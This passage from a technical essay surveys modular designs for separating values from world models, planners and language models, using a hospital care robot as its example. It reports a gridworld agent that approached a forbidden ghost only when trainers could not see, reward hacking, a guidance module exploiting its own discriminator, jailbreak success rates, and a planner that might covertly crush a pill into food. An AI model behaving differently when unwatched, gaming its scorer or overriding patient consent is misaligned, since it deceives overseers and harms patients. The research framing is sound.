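The robot's observations also need grounding, because a rule about refusals can apply only after the perception software has classified what the patient did as a refusal. Suppose three patients turn their heads away from the pill. One has decided that the nausea isn't worth it, one believes the robot is poisoning him, and one is half asleep. If the perception software sends only "refused" each time, the reasoning module receives three identical messages. MedEthEx's principle treats a fully autonomous refusal differently from one based on a false belief, but a robot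 with that principle could not apply it here, because the messages leave out why each patient turned away.

The perception software has then settled a moral question. It also settles one when it decides how sure it must be. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is really refusing, *O* the harm of overriding a real refusal, and *M* the harm of missing a dose that the patient would have taken. Treating the gesture as a refusal does less expected harm when

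$$p\,O > (1-p)\,M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{M}{M+O}$$

If overriding a patient's refusal is four times as bad as missing the dose, the robot should accept a refusal that the classifier rates at least 20% likely. If missing a dose of a heart drug is four times as bad as overriding the patient, the threshold is 80%. An engineer who leaves the threshold at the usual 50% in effect assumes that the two harms are equal for every drug and every patient, although the value module contains no such assumption.

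Designers can move the decision back to the reasoning module by having perception send the probability and the cues behind it, such as closed eyes or spoken words. The reasoning module can then set the threshold. Hughes and Nguyen suggest testing an apparent conflict between values by asking whether better measurement would make it disappear. A better microphone would resolve a conflict that arose because the robot misheard the patient, but if a lucid patient refuses a drug she needs, the conflict remains and somebody has to supply a rule.

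### Categories that the value module has no words for

A world model learns whatever categories help it predict the effects of actions, and these need not match the value module's vocabulary. Suppose it learns that patients who lie still and silent in the evening usually swallow the pill. This category may include patients who are content, sedated or no longer bothering to object. The value module's vocabulary includes consent, refusal and confusion, but none of these terms fits the whole group. If the world model has discarded the differences between these patients, translating its output into the value module's terms cannot restore those differences.

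The world model may also learn a distinction that the interface cannot pass to the value module. For example, it may reliably identify patients who agree to take a pill only to please the robot, because they tend to spit it out later. If the interface has no field for reluctant agreement, the value module receives only "consent", and the robot's moral reasoning does not take the reluctance into account.

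To add a field for reluctant agreement, people have to agree on what counts as reluctant and mark enough examples for the software to recognize it. The world model's categories may also shift when developers retrain it, so someone has to check the translation again after each update.

### Why joint training blurs the boundaries

Keeping the modules strictly apart is inefficient. A value-neutral world model has to preserve every distinction that could matter under any set of values. A world model trained with the agent's values can drop the distinctions that don't matter to them, but its categories then encode preferences. For example, the world model of a robot rewarded for delivering doses might divide patients into those who will swallow and those who won't, which reflects the delivery target even though nobody put a value in the world model.

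Joint training can affect the planner, the component that works out sequences of actions, in a similar way. When developers pass a training signal from the goals back to the planner, its weights shift towards plans that served those goals. Even before it receives any verdict, the planner may eventually favour calling the doctor, and editing the value module would not change that. The agent is then only partly modular, because its components do some of one another's work.

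This argument gives reason to think mixing is likely, but it doesn't show how much information passes between modules in practice. Researchers have measured that in detail in concept bottleneck models, a simpler kind of modular system.

### Named concepts that carry other information

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from its input, such as "black wings" from a photograph of a bird. It then predicts an answer, such as the species, from those concepts. The concepts are a declared interface between two trained networks. A person who spots a wrong concept can correct it and get a new answer.

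*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train such a model. The network *g* predicts concepts from the input *x*, and the network *f* predicts the answer from the concepts. The losses $L_c$ and $L_y$ measure the errors in predicting the true concepts *c* and the true answer *y*.

$$\text{Independent:} \quad \min_g L_c(g(x), c), \qquad \min_f L_y(f(c), y)$$
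$$\text{Sequential:} \quad \min_g L_c(g(x), c), \quad \text{then} \quad \min_f L_y(f(g(x)), y)$$
$$\text{Joint:} \quad \min_{g,f}\ \big[\lambda L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y)\big]$$

In joint training, the concept network learns partly from errors in the final answer. λ sets how much weight training gives to the accuracy of the named concepts. At λ = 0, the system is an ordinary monolithic network, because training does not tie its units to the concepts they are named after.

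Joint training rewards the first network for helping the second by any available means. If it sends each concept as a number between 0 and 1, it can send 0.91 or 0.97 for two birds with black wings and so convey something else about them. This is leakage. Parisini and colleagues distinguish leaked information about the answer from leaked information about other concepts. They measure the first type by comparing how much the predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ reveal about the answer, where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

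$$I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y)$$

They demonstrated leakage with two true-or-false concepts and an answer that is yes if either concept is true. If each concept is true half the time, independently of the other, the first concept's true value gives 0.31 bits of information about the answer. A predicted value that fully revealed the answer would give 0.81 bits. In a model trained jointly with λ = 0.01, the number labelled "concept 1" strongly predicted both the answer and the other concept.

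In the ward, the two concepts might be "the patient is confused" and "the missed dose is dangerous", and the system would call the doctor if either holds. In a leaky model, the number for confusion would rise whenever a call was right, even if the patient was lucid. A nurse who knows the patient is lucid would correct the number to 0, which might cancel a call that the danger justified. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also notes that human corrections can make a leaky model less accurate, because they replace the extra information with only what the concept's name stands for.

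Leakage is hard to detect from accuracy alone. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team within the concept "young" because this helps it predict that a person is male, and its answers don't get worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* suggests that one sign of leakage is a model performing better than anyone could from the true concepts.

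Leakage scores can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' two scores to four designs, each trained once. Leakage about the answer was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for the worst design. An energy-based model scored 0.002, but it did so by predicting the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. The care robot's selector, which also receives the raw observation, could likewise get a very low leakage score by ignoring the verdict.

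### A defence of leakage

The strict remedy for leakage is to train the two networks independently and round each concept to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues point out that this rules it out by definition. How much performance suffers depends on whether the named concepts cover what the task needs.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that, in practice, a model's named concepts rarely contain all the information its task requires. A model without the concept "scales", for example, will struggle to identify reptiles. On a bird dataset reduced to 22 named concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model that also passed along 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%.

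The leaky model remained correctable because its training included an extra penalty. The trainer replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones and penalized any errors that remained in the answer:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)), y\big)\big]$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the message after the replacement. To reduce this penalty, the second network has to use the named concepts whenever they help, and use the unnamed numbers only for information the concepts lack. In one design, the penalty increased training time by about 10%.

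Espinosa Zarlenga also checked which inputs mattered most to each species. The leaky model and the strict model shared 4.31 of their five largest weights on average. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. A leaky model without the penalty shared only 2.01 with the strict one.

This is good evidence that people can correct a leaky model, but an auditor needs more than that. Five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and much of the 26-point gain probably comes from information that no one has named. That may be acceptable for identifying birds, but in the care robot the unnamed numbers could carry the delivery target, and the log would show only "refusal", "lucid" and "dose can wait". Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model learn misleading shortcuts, but treats this as a problem of neural networks in general.

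The two sides mean partly different things by an interpretable model. Parisini and colleagues require that a person be able to trace the output to the named concepts alone. Espinosa Zarlenga prefers a useful partial explanation to a complete account of a much less accurate model. A hospital that only wants nurses to be able to correct the robot's mistakes could accept Espinosa Zarlenga's standard, but one that has to establish which values the robot acts on needs something closer to Parisini and colleagues' standard.

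The size of the message also matters. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that these richer representations tend to amplify leakage, and describes rounding the concepts as an improvised way to limit the information they carry.

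### Controlling where a network learns

A narrow message limits what one module can tell another while the robot is running. It doesn't stop training from storing goal information in the planner. Gradient routing addresses that problem by controlling which weights each piece of training data can change. In ordinary training, an algorithm works backwards from the error to calculate how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the signal along each connection by a chosen factor α:

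$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

The sum runs over every part *u* of the network that directly receives the output of part *v*. With α = 1 this is ordinary training, and with α = 0 the signal stops. The trainer can choose different values of α for each example, so that examples of one kind change only one region of the network. These choices don't change how the network calculates its output.

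In a first test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other. To look for leakage, they trained a second decoder on the 5–9 half alone. It reconstructed 5–9 well but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. An auditor could likewise train a decoder to recover information that a hidden vector is supposed to exclude. Failure would suggest that the information is absent but wouldn't prove it, since a better decoder might succeed.

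Their second test is closer to a modular agent. An agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid where it was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. In some episodes the trainers could not see which one it reached, and the agent could tell which squares they could see. An ordinarily trained agent learned to avoid the ghost when the trainers could see it and to approach a nearby ghost when they couldn't. With gradient routing, when the trainers could see the result, diamond episodes trained one part of the agent and ghost episodes trained another. The researchers then ran the agent using only the diamond part. When the trainers could see 5% of the squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight.

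Related material tends to collect in the chosen region even when it isn't labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. When they routed the word "California" to a single number inside a language model, that number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but it also means that a region may contain more than its label suggests. If developers routed examples of refused medicine to one region, it might also absorb complaints about food or requests to be left alone.

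### Newer results on removable knowledge

Since 2025, researchers have tested routing mostly as a way to remove dangerous knowledge from language models. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used it to confine Spanish to a small set of weights in a bilingual model, then deleted those weights. They left some Spanish text unlabelled to see how much Spanish the rest of the network would learn from it. In one run, the remaining weights learned as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled tokens (words or word fragments) as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leakage rate of about 0.7%. In the largest model in this test, which had 64 million weights, the rate stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more.

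A separate test removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method made the model learn other subjects about 5% to 6% more slowly. Relearning biology took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 for a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model a removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. When only half the data had labels, the model without the modules knew as much about the removed subjects as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Filtering out the labelled data instead left as much knowledge as 85% of ordinary training. They deliberately kept the separation partial, because stricter isolation makes a module less competent. In the 800-million-weight model, the specialist texts also changed the shared weights half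 the time. They tested models of up to 5 billion weights.

These methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead modifies a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. The method adds new experts, trains the router to send hazardous material to them, and then deletes those experts. In the 35-billion-weight model Qwen3.5, this lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed a general knowledge score by less than 3 points.

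Roland and colleagues did not know whether their separation would survive the further training that developers usually do. Jin and colleagues tested their own method with 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, and the hazardous biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best competing method, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. But Jin and colleagues say that some of the knowledge stays in the original experts and in weights that their relocation step never changes, so they add a separate cleanup step after the deletion.

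Values may be harder to confine than the knowledge that all three studies removed. Developers can label a text as virology, but a delivery target affects almost everything the care robot does. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap heavily. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) addresses reward hacking, which is closer to values. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. The paper uses routing to try to confine this behavior to a removable add-on, but the method can fail to remove it.

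### What separation costs

The remedies close different routes between modules:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still get through | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training with rounded messages | Hidden information in the declared message | Anything the receiver observes directly | 47.6% accuracy, against 73.3% for a leaky model |
| Freezing one module while training the next | Changes to the frozen module that suit the other | Extra information already in its output | Frozen language model: add-ons interfere when combined |
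| Leaky messages with a correction penalty | Corrections that have no effect | Unnamed information | About 10% more training time |
| Gradient routing | Labelled data changing the wrong weights | Some unlabelled data, and messages at run time | About 5% to 6% more computation |

These performance losses were measured on different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. The first is the largest, but it was measured with a vocabulary of only 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga found that strict models lose the most performance when concepts are missing, which suggests that better vocabularies would reduce the loss from separation.

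Freezing a value module is the simplest remedy, and it protects the module from changes that would suit the selector. It gives less protection in the other direction, because the selector still learns from whatever the frozen module sends. Roland and colleagues also tested small add-ons trained on top of a frozen language model. Used one at a time, these worked about as well as routed modules, but performance generally fell when several were active together. Modules trained separately can also fail to fit together, as happened with Dargasz's delivery agent.

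None of these remedies helps much if the selector can reconstruct the moral question from the camera image. Jahn and colleagues mention that their Moral Module could filter out morally salient features before forwarding the observation. Removing the patient's expression would prevent the selector from using it to overrule the verdict, but the selector also couldn't use it to detect that the patient had fallen asleep during the reminder.

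A hospital could start with narrow messages and keep the raw recordings for review. Whenever a nurse finds that the robot made a mistake because a message left something out, the designers could add a field for it. This would improve the robot more slowly than joint training, and some patients would be worse off because of the missing fields. But each new field would have a name, a date and a case that prompted it, so a family could see when the robot began to distinguish nausea from confusion.

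## Value modules attached to language models

A hospital that builds its care robot around an existing language model usually can't retrain that model from scratch. It can leave the model's weights unchanged and attach a value module that influences each reply as the model generates it. The hospital could then replace the module without changing the model. The module's degree of control depends on what information it can pass to the model, and when.

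### Reweighting the words a fixed model proposes

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The simplest attached value module is a scorer, often a reward model, that changes the probabilities before the draw. Let *x* be the text so far, *y* a possible next word and *r* the scorer's reward for that word:

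$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. β controls how closely the result follows the base model, and a smaller β gives the scorer more influence. The formula maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities depart from the old ones.

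Suppose a patient refuses a vitamin pill and the robot's reply begins "Then I will". With invented rewards for three possible next words, the formula gives:

| Next word | Base model | Reward | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| call | 60% | 0 | 58% | 42% | 21% |
| wait | 30% | +1 | 35% | 57% | 79% |
| insist | 10% | −2 | 6% | 1% | under 0.1% |

At β = 1, "wait" gets a weight of 0.30 × e ≈ 0.82. "Call" stays at 0.60, and "insist" falls to 0.10 × e⁻² ≈ 0.01. The weights add up to 1.43, so the probability of "wait" is 0.82/1.43, or 57%.

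The scorer can only reweight what the model proposes, so a word with a base probability of zero stays at zero, however good it would be. A finite penalty also can't remove a word completely. At β = 1 the robot would still insist in about one in a hundred such replies, so a hospital that wants to forbid insisting also needs a guard.

The harder problem is where the rewards come from. People can judge a finished reply, but "Then I will wait" might continue with "until lunch" or with "until you are asleep". If *R* is the reward for the finished reply, the exact reward for a single word is

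$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(R/\beta)\big]$$

where the average covers every way the base model might complete the reply after that word. Nobody can compute this average for a real vocabulary. Practical methods have to estimate it, score unfinished text directly, or generate several complete replies and compare them.

The early methods are now mainly useful as baselines. PPLM (2020) used a classifier's gradient to adjust the model's internal activity at each word. GeDi and DExperts (both 2021) shifted the word probabilities instead. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, tested all three on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, using harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. Without guidance, the model produced harmful content for 67.0% of the requests. The rate was 48.5% with PPLM, 32.0% with GeDi and 29.0% with DExperts.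 A short safety instruction placed before the request lowered the rate to 37.0%, a larger reduction than PPLM achieved.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of GeDi and DExperts to these methods' reliance on word probabilities, which give only indirect control over where a whole reply is heading. Chen's group presented an alternative, the Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT), at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Like PPLM, SVGT follows a classifier's gradient, but it calculates the gradient in a separate module and delivers the result differently.

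### The Stable Value Guidance Transformer step by step

Each layer of a language model passes lists of numbers, called hidden states, to the next layer. Chen and colleagues argue that these states change too much from one context to another to hold values reliably. SVGT therefore freezes the base model and keeps value representations in a module with its own weights.

The module first reads the hidden states at one layer, the 20th of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. It condenses them into a vector $h_v$ for the current text and a vector $h_p$ for the user's prompt. Two encoders then map these vectors into the value space:

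$$z = \mathcal{R}\Big(f_u(h_v) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}\big(f_c(h_v), f_c(h_p)\big)\Big)$$

The encoder $f_u$ checks the text alone for signs of harm, while $f_c$ evaluates it in the context of the prompt. For example, the reply "Yes, take two more" may be harmless after a question about vitamins but dangerous after one about sleeping pills. λ is a learned weight, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a small network that refines the sum. The result *z* has 128 numbers in the smaller models and 256 in the larger ones.

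Next, a discriminator *D* gives *z* a single score. The paper's main text describes higher scores as better aligned, but its training labels and detailed formulas treat them as more harmful. With $s = \max(D(z), 0)$ as the risk and *g* as its gradient, the correction is essentially

$$\Delta z = -\eta\, s\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

where η is 1 by default. A score of zero or less produces no correction. The discriminator is a single linear layer, so its gradient points the same way everywhere, and the correction is simply the shortest step that brings the score down to zero.

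The base model cannot use this correction directly, so a component called the bridge converts it into 5 to 10 "bridge tokens", vectors inserted just after the prompt. The later layers can attend to these tokens as they attend to words. Each token mixes the state at the end of the prompt with the translated correction. At the start of training the tokens almost copy that state, and the correction gains influence only as the bridge learns to use it.

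SVGT recalculates the guidance every five tokens and blends it with the old:

$$B_t = 0.8\,B_{t-5} + 0.2\,B_t^{\text{new}}$$

This smooths out momentary noise but also makes the bridge tokens slower to change. If a reply suddenly turns dangerous, they take three updates, or 15 tokens, to move about halfway to their new values (1 − 0.8³ = 49%).

Training has three stages:

1. The first encoder and the discriminator learn from standalone texts labelled harmful or harmless.
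2. The second encoder learns from prompts paired with responses. The first encoder keeps learning, but at one-fiftieth of the rate, so that it retains most of what it learned.
3. Everything except the bridge is frozen. The bridge learns from prompts paired with safe responses, with the loss $0.5\,L_{\text{ce}} + 2.0\,L_{\text{safe}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{reg}}$.

In the third stage, $L_{\text{ce}}$ rewards reproducing the safe response, $L_{\text{safe}}$ penalizes a high risk score at every position, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the bridge tokens about as large as an ordinary hidden state. Although the discriminator is frozen, the bridge may still learn to get low risk scores by exploiting the discriminator's mistakes, a form of overoptimization.

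### Fewer successful attacks, at a cost in speed

Chen and colleagues compared SVGT with several alternatives, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the model itself on pairs of better and worse responses. RE-Control, a 2024 method, also uses a separate value model but edits the hidden states directly.

| Method | Attack success, Llama-3.2-3B | Attack success, Mistral-7B |
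|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| Written safety instruction | 37.0% | 38.8% |
| RE-Control | 30.5% | 28.7% |
| DPO | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| SVGT | 18.5% | 17.2% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 attempts, with five automatically generated attacks for each of 200 harmful behaviours. HarmBench's classifier, rather than SVGT, judged the replies. On a sample of 100 prompts, three other judges, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave nearly the same results, with 63% to 67% without guidance and 20% to 21% with it.

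On the Llama model, SVGT increased response time by between 52% and 65% and memory use by 3%. Accuracy fell from 55% to 53% on a general knowledge test and from 64% to 61% on school mathematics. The model refused 16.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 14.8%.

The paper's main claim, that SVGT generally reduces "harmful scores" by over 70%, is much weaker evidence because the scores come from SVGT's own discriminator, and the third training stage trained the bridge to lower them. Even by this measure, the reduction exceeds 70% for all four models on the WildGuardMix dataset but for only one of them on BeaverTails.

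The refusal rates are also unreliable, because the program that counts refusals looks for phrases such as "I cannot". When a researcher asked GPT-2 for help destroying a historical artefact, the guided reply began "I cannot recommend it enough" and went on to praise preservation resources. The paper records this as a refusal. GPT-2 is old and very small, but the example shows how a module can earn a good safety score for a reply that makes no sense.

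The comparison with DPO does not show that SVGT beats careful fine-tuning, because Chen and colleagues trained only a small set of add-on weights for DPO, on texts of at most 256 tokens. They also don't say whether the automated attacks targeted the guided model or only the base model. An attacker who can test the complete system might find prompts that defeat both the base model and the value module. The largest model they tested has 7 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the far larger models in wide use.

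Another baseline, prefix tuning, helps estimate how much the live value signal contributes. It inserts ten learned vectors that stay the same throughout every conversation. Trained with the same safety penalty as SVGT, it reduced attack success from 67.0% to 31.5%, about 73% of SVGT's improvement, without a value module reading the conversation. The live signal may account for the other 13 percentage points, though the two designs also differ in other ways. A direct test would keep the bridge and replace the correction with a constant, but none of the reported ablations does this.

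### What a person could read in the value space

SVGT's value module has separate weights, but it takes the base model's hidden states as input. If the base model represents a disguised request as innocent, the value module receives that representation. Chen and colleagues report that the discriminator fails in roughly 10% of cases, particularly when role-play or a chain of steps hides the harmful intent.

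The value space performed worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations not used in training. Its AUROC, the probability that a harmful example scores higher than a harmless one, fell from 0.963 on familiar data to 0.794, where 0.5 is guessing. A simple linear classifier applied to the same hidden states fell from 0.880 to 0.554. So the extra structure preserves a useful signal, but it doesn't make the module independent of context. Each base model also had its own separately trained module, and a hospital that updated its robot's language model would probably have to train a new module too.

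The training data also covers less than the word "values" implies. Its labels only distinguish harmful text from harmless text, and all three replies to the refused medicine (accepting the refusal, promising a reminder or offering to call the doctor) would probably count as harmless. The risk score would then be zero for each, so SVGT would make no correction, and the balance between autonomy and welfare would depend on the base model.

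The 256 numbers in the value space are unlabelled, and a person can interpret only the risk score that the discriminator calculates from them. Because the correction always points in the same direction, the bridge effectively receives only one number from the value module, the distance of the text past the boundary on the wrong side. The module can signal that a reply is risky, but not whether the risk is to privacy, autonomy or health.

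An auditor could still plot this score as the model writes its reply. When Chen and colleagues did so for five adversarial prompts, the score stayed high in the unguided model and fell during the guided replies. They also found that when the model was asked how to make a bomb, the module made it 46 percentage points more likely to begin with "I", the usual start of a refusal. By the twentieth step, "dangerous" had become 20 points more likely. These measurements show how the module changes the model's wording, but a family would learn almost nothing from them about which value the robot had applied.

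A value space can be more readable if its designers tie it to named values. Kim and colleagues built one called HIVES. A panel of seven language models first placed each text in a hierarchy of values, duties or rights, and people settled the cases that remained unresolved. Training then drew texts closer together if they belonged to the same branch and took the same side, for or against. Finally, it aligned the hierarchies through 274 shared reference points and a plainly worded list of 158 duties, 142 values and 107 rights.

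An auditor could list the named duties nearest to any sentence the robot says. If SVGT's encoders had learned from such reference points, its corrections could show which duty was at stake. The names would still be only as reliable as the language models' votes. Kim and colleagues themselves use broad named values, rather than positions in HIVES, for the intensity scores that people have to interpret.

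### A language model sets goals and a planner finds the steps

*Bridging Values and Behavior* presents ValuePlanner, an agent that uses a language model and a classical planner to decide what to do, whereas SVGT influences wording. The language model receives a description of a simulated home and seven weights for the agent's values. In one role it generates a list of subgoals, and in another it checks whether different subgoals would gain more weighted value. After four rounds of these checks, the list goes to the planner.

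Each subgoal is a statement in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. For example, `(filled_with_liquid cup_1)` means that a particular cup should end up full. The planner, Fast Downward, searches for a sequence of permitted actions that achieves the subgoal. After each success, the language model reviews the remaining subgoals and may merge or reorder them. If the planner fails, the language model looks for the mistake.

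These messages are easy to read, and the planner stops the language model from acting on impossible ideas. The paper treats a planning failure as proof that a subgoal is unreachable, but Fast Downward stops after 15 seconds and may just have run out of time.

The researchers tested ValuePlanner in ten scenarios, which combined five value profiles with two starting conditions, such as rested or exhausted. They compared it with four other language-model agents:

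| Agent | Value gain | Match with assigned values | Types of action used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

A language model scored the first two measures. To calculate the match, the model inferred each agent's ranking of values from its actions alone and compared that with the assigned ranking. The match matters most for an audit, and on this measure ValuePlanner did no better than ReAct, which simply alternates between reasoning and acting. With its separate value reasoning, ValuePlanner achieved more as judged by the language model, but its values were no easier to infer from its behaviour than ReAct's.

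The higher value gain may also have little to do with dividing the agent into modules. Without any criticism, ValuePlanner scored 12.42, barely above the best competitor. Two rounds of criticism raised the score to 14.61 and four raised it to 17.08, so most of the advantage came from repeated checking, which a monolithic agent could do too. Removing the later review of subgoals raised the score to 18.30, though more of the agent's actions failed (5.13% compared with 2.97%). With only ten scenarios and a spread of 7 to 8 points, this last increase could easily be due to chance.

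In two small human studies, people's preferences between pairs of runs largely agreed with the automated scores, and people who watched ValuePlanner's behaviour inferred its values better than chance. The researchers did not test whether people could infer the other agents' values equally well.

On a ward, ValuePlanner's main weakness would be that its subgoals must describe only the desired result and leave the method to the planner. Suppose the language model sets the subgoal that the patient has taken the pill. The planner, which has no values, looks for a short sequence of actions and may choose to stir a crushed pill into porridge if that action is available. Respect for autonomy depends heavily on how the robot gets the patient to take the medicine, but ValuePlanner does no value reasoning when it chooses the method. A designer would have to make consent a condition of giving medicine,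 or have a guard check the plan before the robot carries it out.

The seven values would also need changing. The researchers merged benevolence and conformity into one value, "stewardship", because the simulated agent lives alone, but in nursing, caring for a patient can conflict with following the rules.

### A verifier trained on what people actually did

ValuePlanner's critic and generator are the same language model with different instructions, so they are likely to share the same biases. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, use a separately trained verifier to avoid this. A language model proposes several actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and the verifier scores how well each fits the context *C* and a value profile *V*:

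$$a^* = \arg\max_{a_i} f_{\text{ver}}(a_i, C, V)$$

This is the reweighting formula applied to a handful of complete actions, with β so small that the highest-scoring one always wins.

In this design, the values describe a person the agent is supposed to imitate. Zhang and colleagues assembled 1.1 million records from 15,571 people: Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, Reddit comments, and visits logged on Foursquare. An automated tool estimated each person's values on Schwartz's ten dimensions. They trained the verifier on the resulting combinations of context, values and action.

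A small experiment illustrates the bias they wanted to avoid. They told GPT-4o to play a tired IT worker who valued self-direction at 0.9 and asked how he would spend the evening. When his hedonism score was 0.5 or lower, the model chose the gym almost every time. At 0.6, it still chose the gym in about 93% of trials.

Asking for more reasoning made the simulated population less like the real one. When agents reasoned about their values through prompts, the spread of values was 7% wider than in the real population before any rounds of evaluation and 41% narrower after four. With the trained verifier, it was 1% wider. ValuePlanner's repeated criticism might likewise exaggerate the values with the largest weights, although the two systems do different jobs.

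The verifier had a smaller effect on accuracy. For Yelp users held out of training, the language model predicted 22% of ratings correctly without fine-tuning and 43% after fine-tuning on real behaviour. The verifier added only 4 percentage points. It helped more in predicting the kind of place a person would visit next, where accuracy rose from 23% to 32%. The full system predicted the sentiment of reviews with 36% accuracy, slightly below the 38% of the agents that reasoned through prompts. Rounds of selection beyond about the fourth did not help.

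Unlike SVGT, the verifier has named values that an auditor can inspect. Its attention weights show which of the ten values it emphasizes in a given context, and its learned representations fall roughly into the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, apart from achievement. But the average weights were similar across three different Reddit forums, and the words most associated with conformity include "confused". Attention weights also don't show what caused a choice. An auditor could test this by changing a value, but would have to change it separately for the verifier and for the language model that proposes the actions, because both receive the value profile.

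A hospital could train a similar verifier on records of how nurses respond to refusals. It would favour what nurses with a given value profile usually do, including what they do in a hurry on a short-staffed ward. The verifier might be better suited to predicting whether a particular patient will hide a pill than to deciding how the robot should respond.

### A separate model for each community

People on a ward may disagree about values, and one profile can't represent them all. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) combines a general language model with a pool of smaller ones, each trained on texts that represent a particular community or perspective. The general model might collect comments on a refusal from models that represent nurses, patients' groups and a religious community. Depending on the goal, it could then write a reply that covers all three views or one based on the view the patient prefers.

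The paper reports better pluralistic alignment across several models and datasets. The general model can be a closed commercial system because its weights don't have to change. Each community model in the tested design has about 7 billion weights, which the paper describes as a small addition to a general model with hundreds of billions. Five community models would add about 9% to a model with 400 billion weights. In a robot that runs a 7-billion-weight model on its own hardware, they would raise the total to 42 billion, six times the original size.

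A community that objects to how the system represents it could point to the texts behind its model, or supply a new model. But representative texts are hard to collect, and the paper notes that people who belong to several communities pose a further challenge. A devout nurse who is also a patient may not agree with any of the three communities' models. What people write about refusing treatment may also differ from what they want when they are ill.

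An auditor could check whether the general model uses the comments it receives by removing one community's model and rerunning the same refusal cases. Unchanged replies would suggest that the system does not use that community's comments, unless those comments matched the ones from the other models.

Chen and colleagues suggest that hospitals and other users could swap or combine SVGT modules in a similar way to suit different cultures, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how several competing modules would behave together. The modules might interfere with one another, as Roland and colleagues' add-ons did. With plain-text comments, a person can at least see that the nurses' model recommends calling the doctor while the patients' model recommends waiting. Blended bridge tokens would hide that conflict.

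## Agents built from a world model, an objective and a planner

Designers who attach a value module to a language model have to work with whatever that model already does. Four proposals for much more capable agents instead include values in the original design. In each, one component evaluates a world model's predictions, and a planner searches for actions that this component rates highly or at least permits.

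| Design | Where the values sit | Who can change them | What the planner may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's architecture | Hard-wired costs, and a critic that learns to predict them | Designers set the costs, and experience changes the critic | Carry out the plan with the lowest predicted cost |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | A mathematical safety specification | Ideally the public, by deliberating about acceptable risk | Follow any policy that a verifier has certified |
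| Scientist AI | A safety rule in words and a risk threshold | Whoever deploys the system | Propose actions, which a separate system can reject |
| Byrnes's brain-like design | Fixed reward circuits, and what the learner comes to want because of them | Designers can change the circuits, but only experience changes the wants | Pursue whatever the rewards have taught it to value |

### LeCun's search for the cheapest plan

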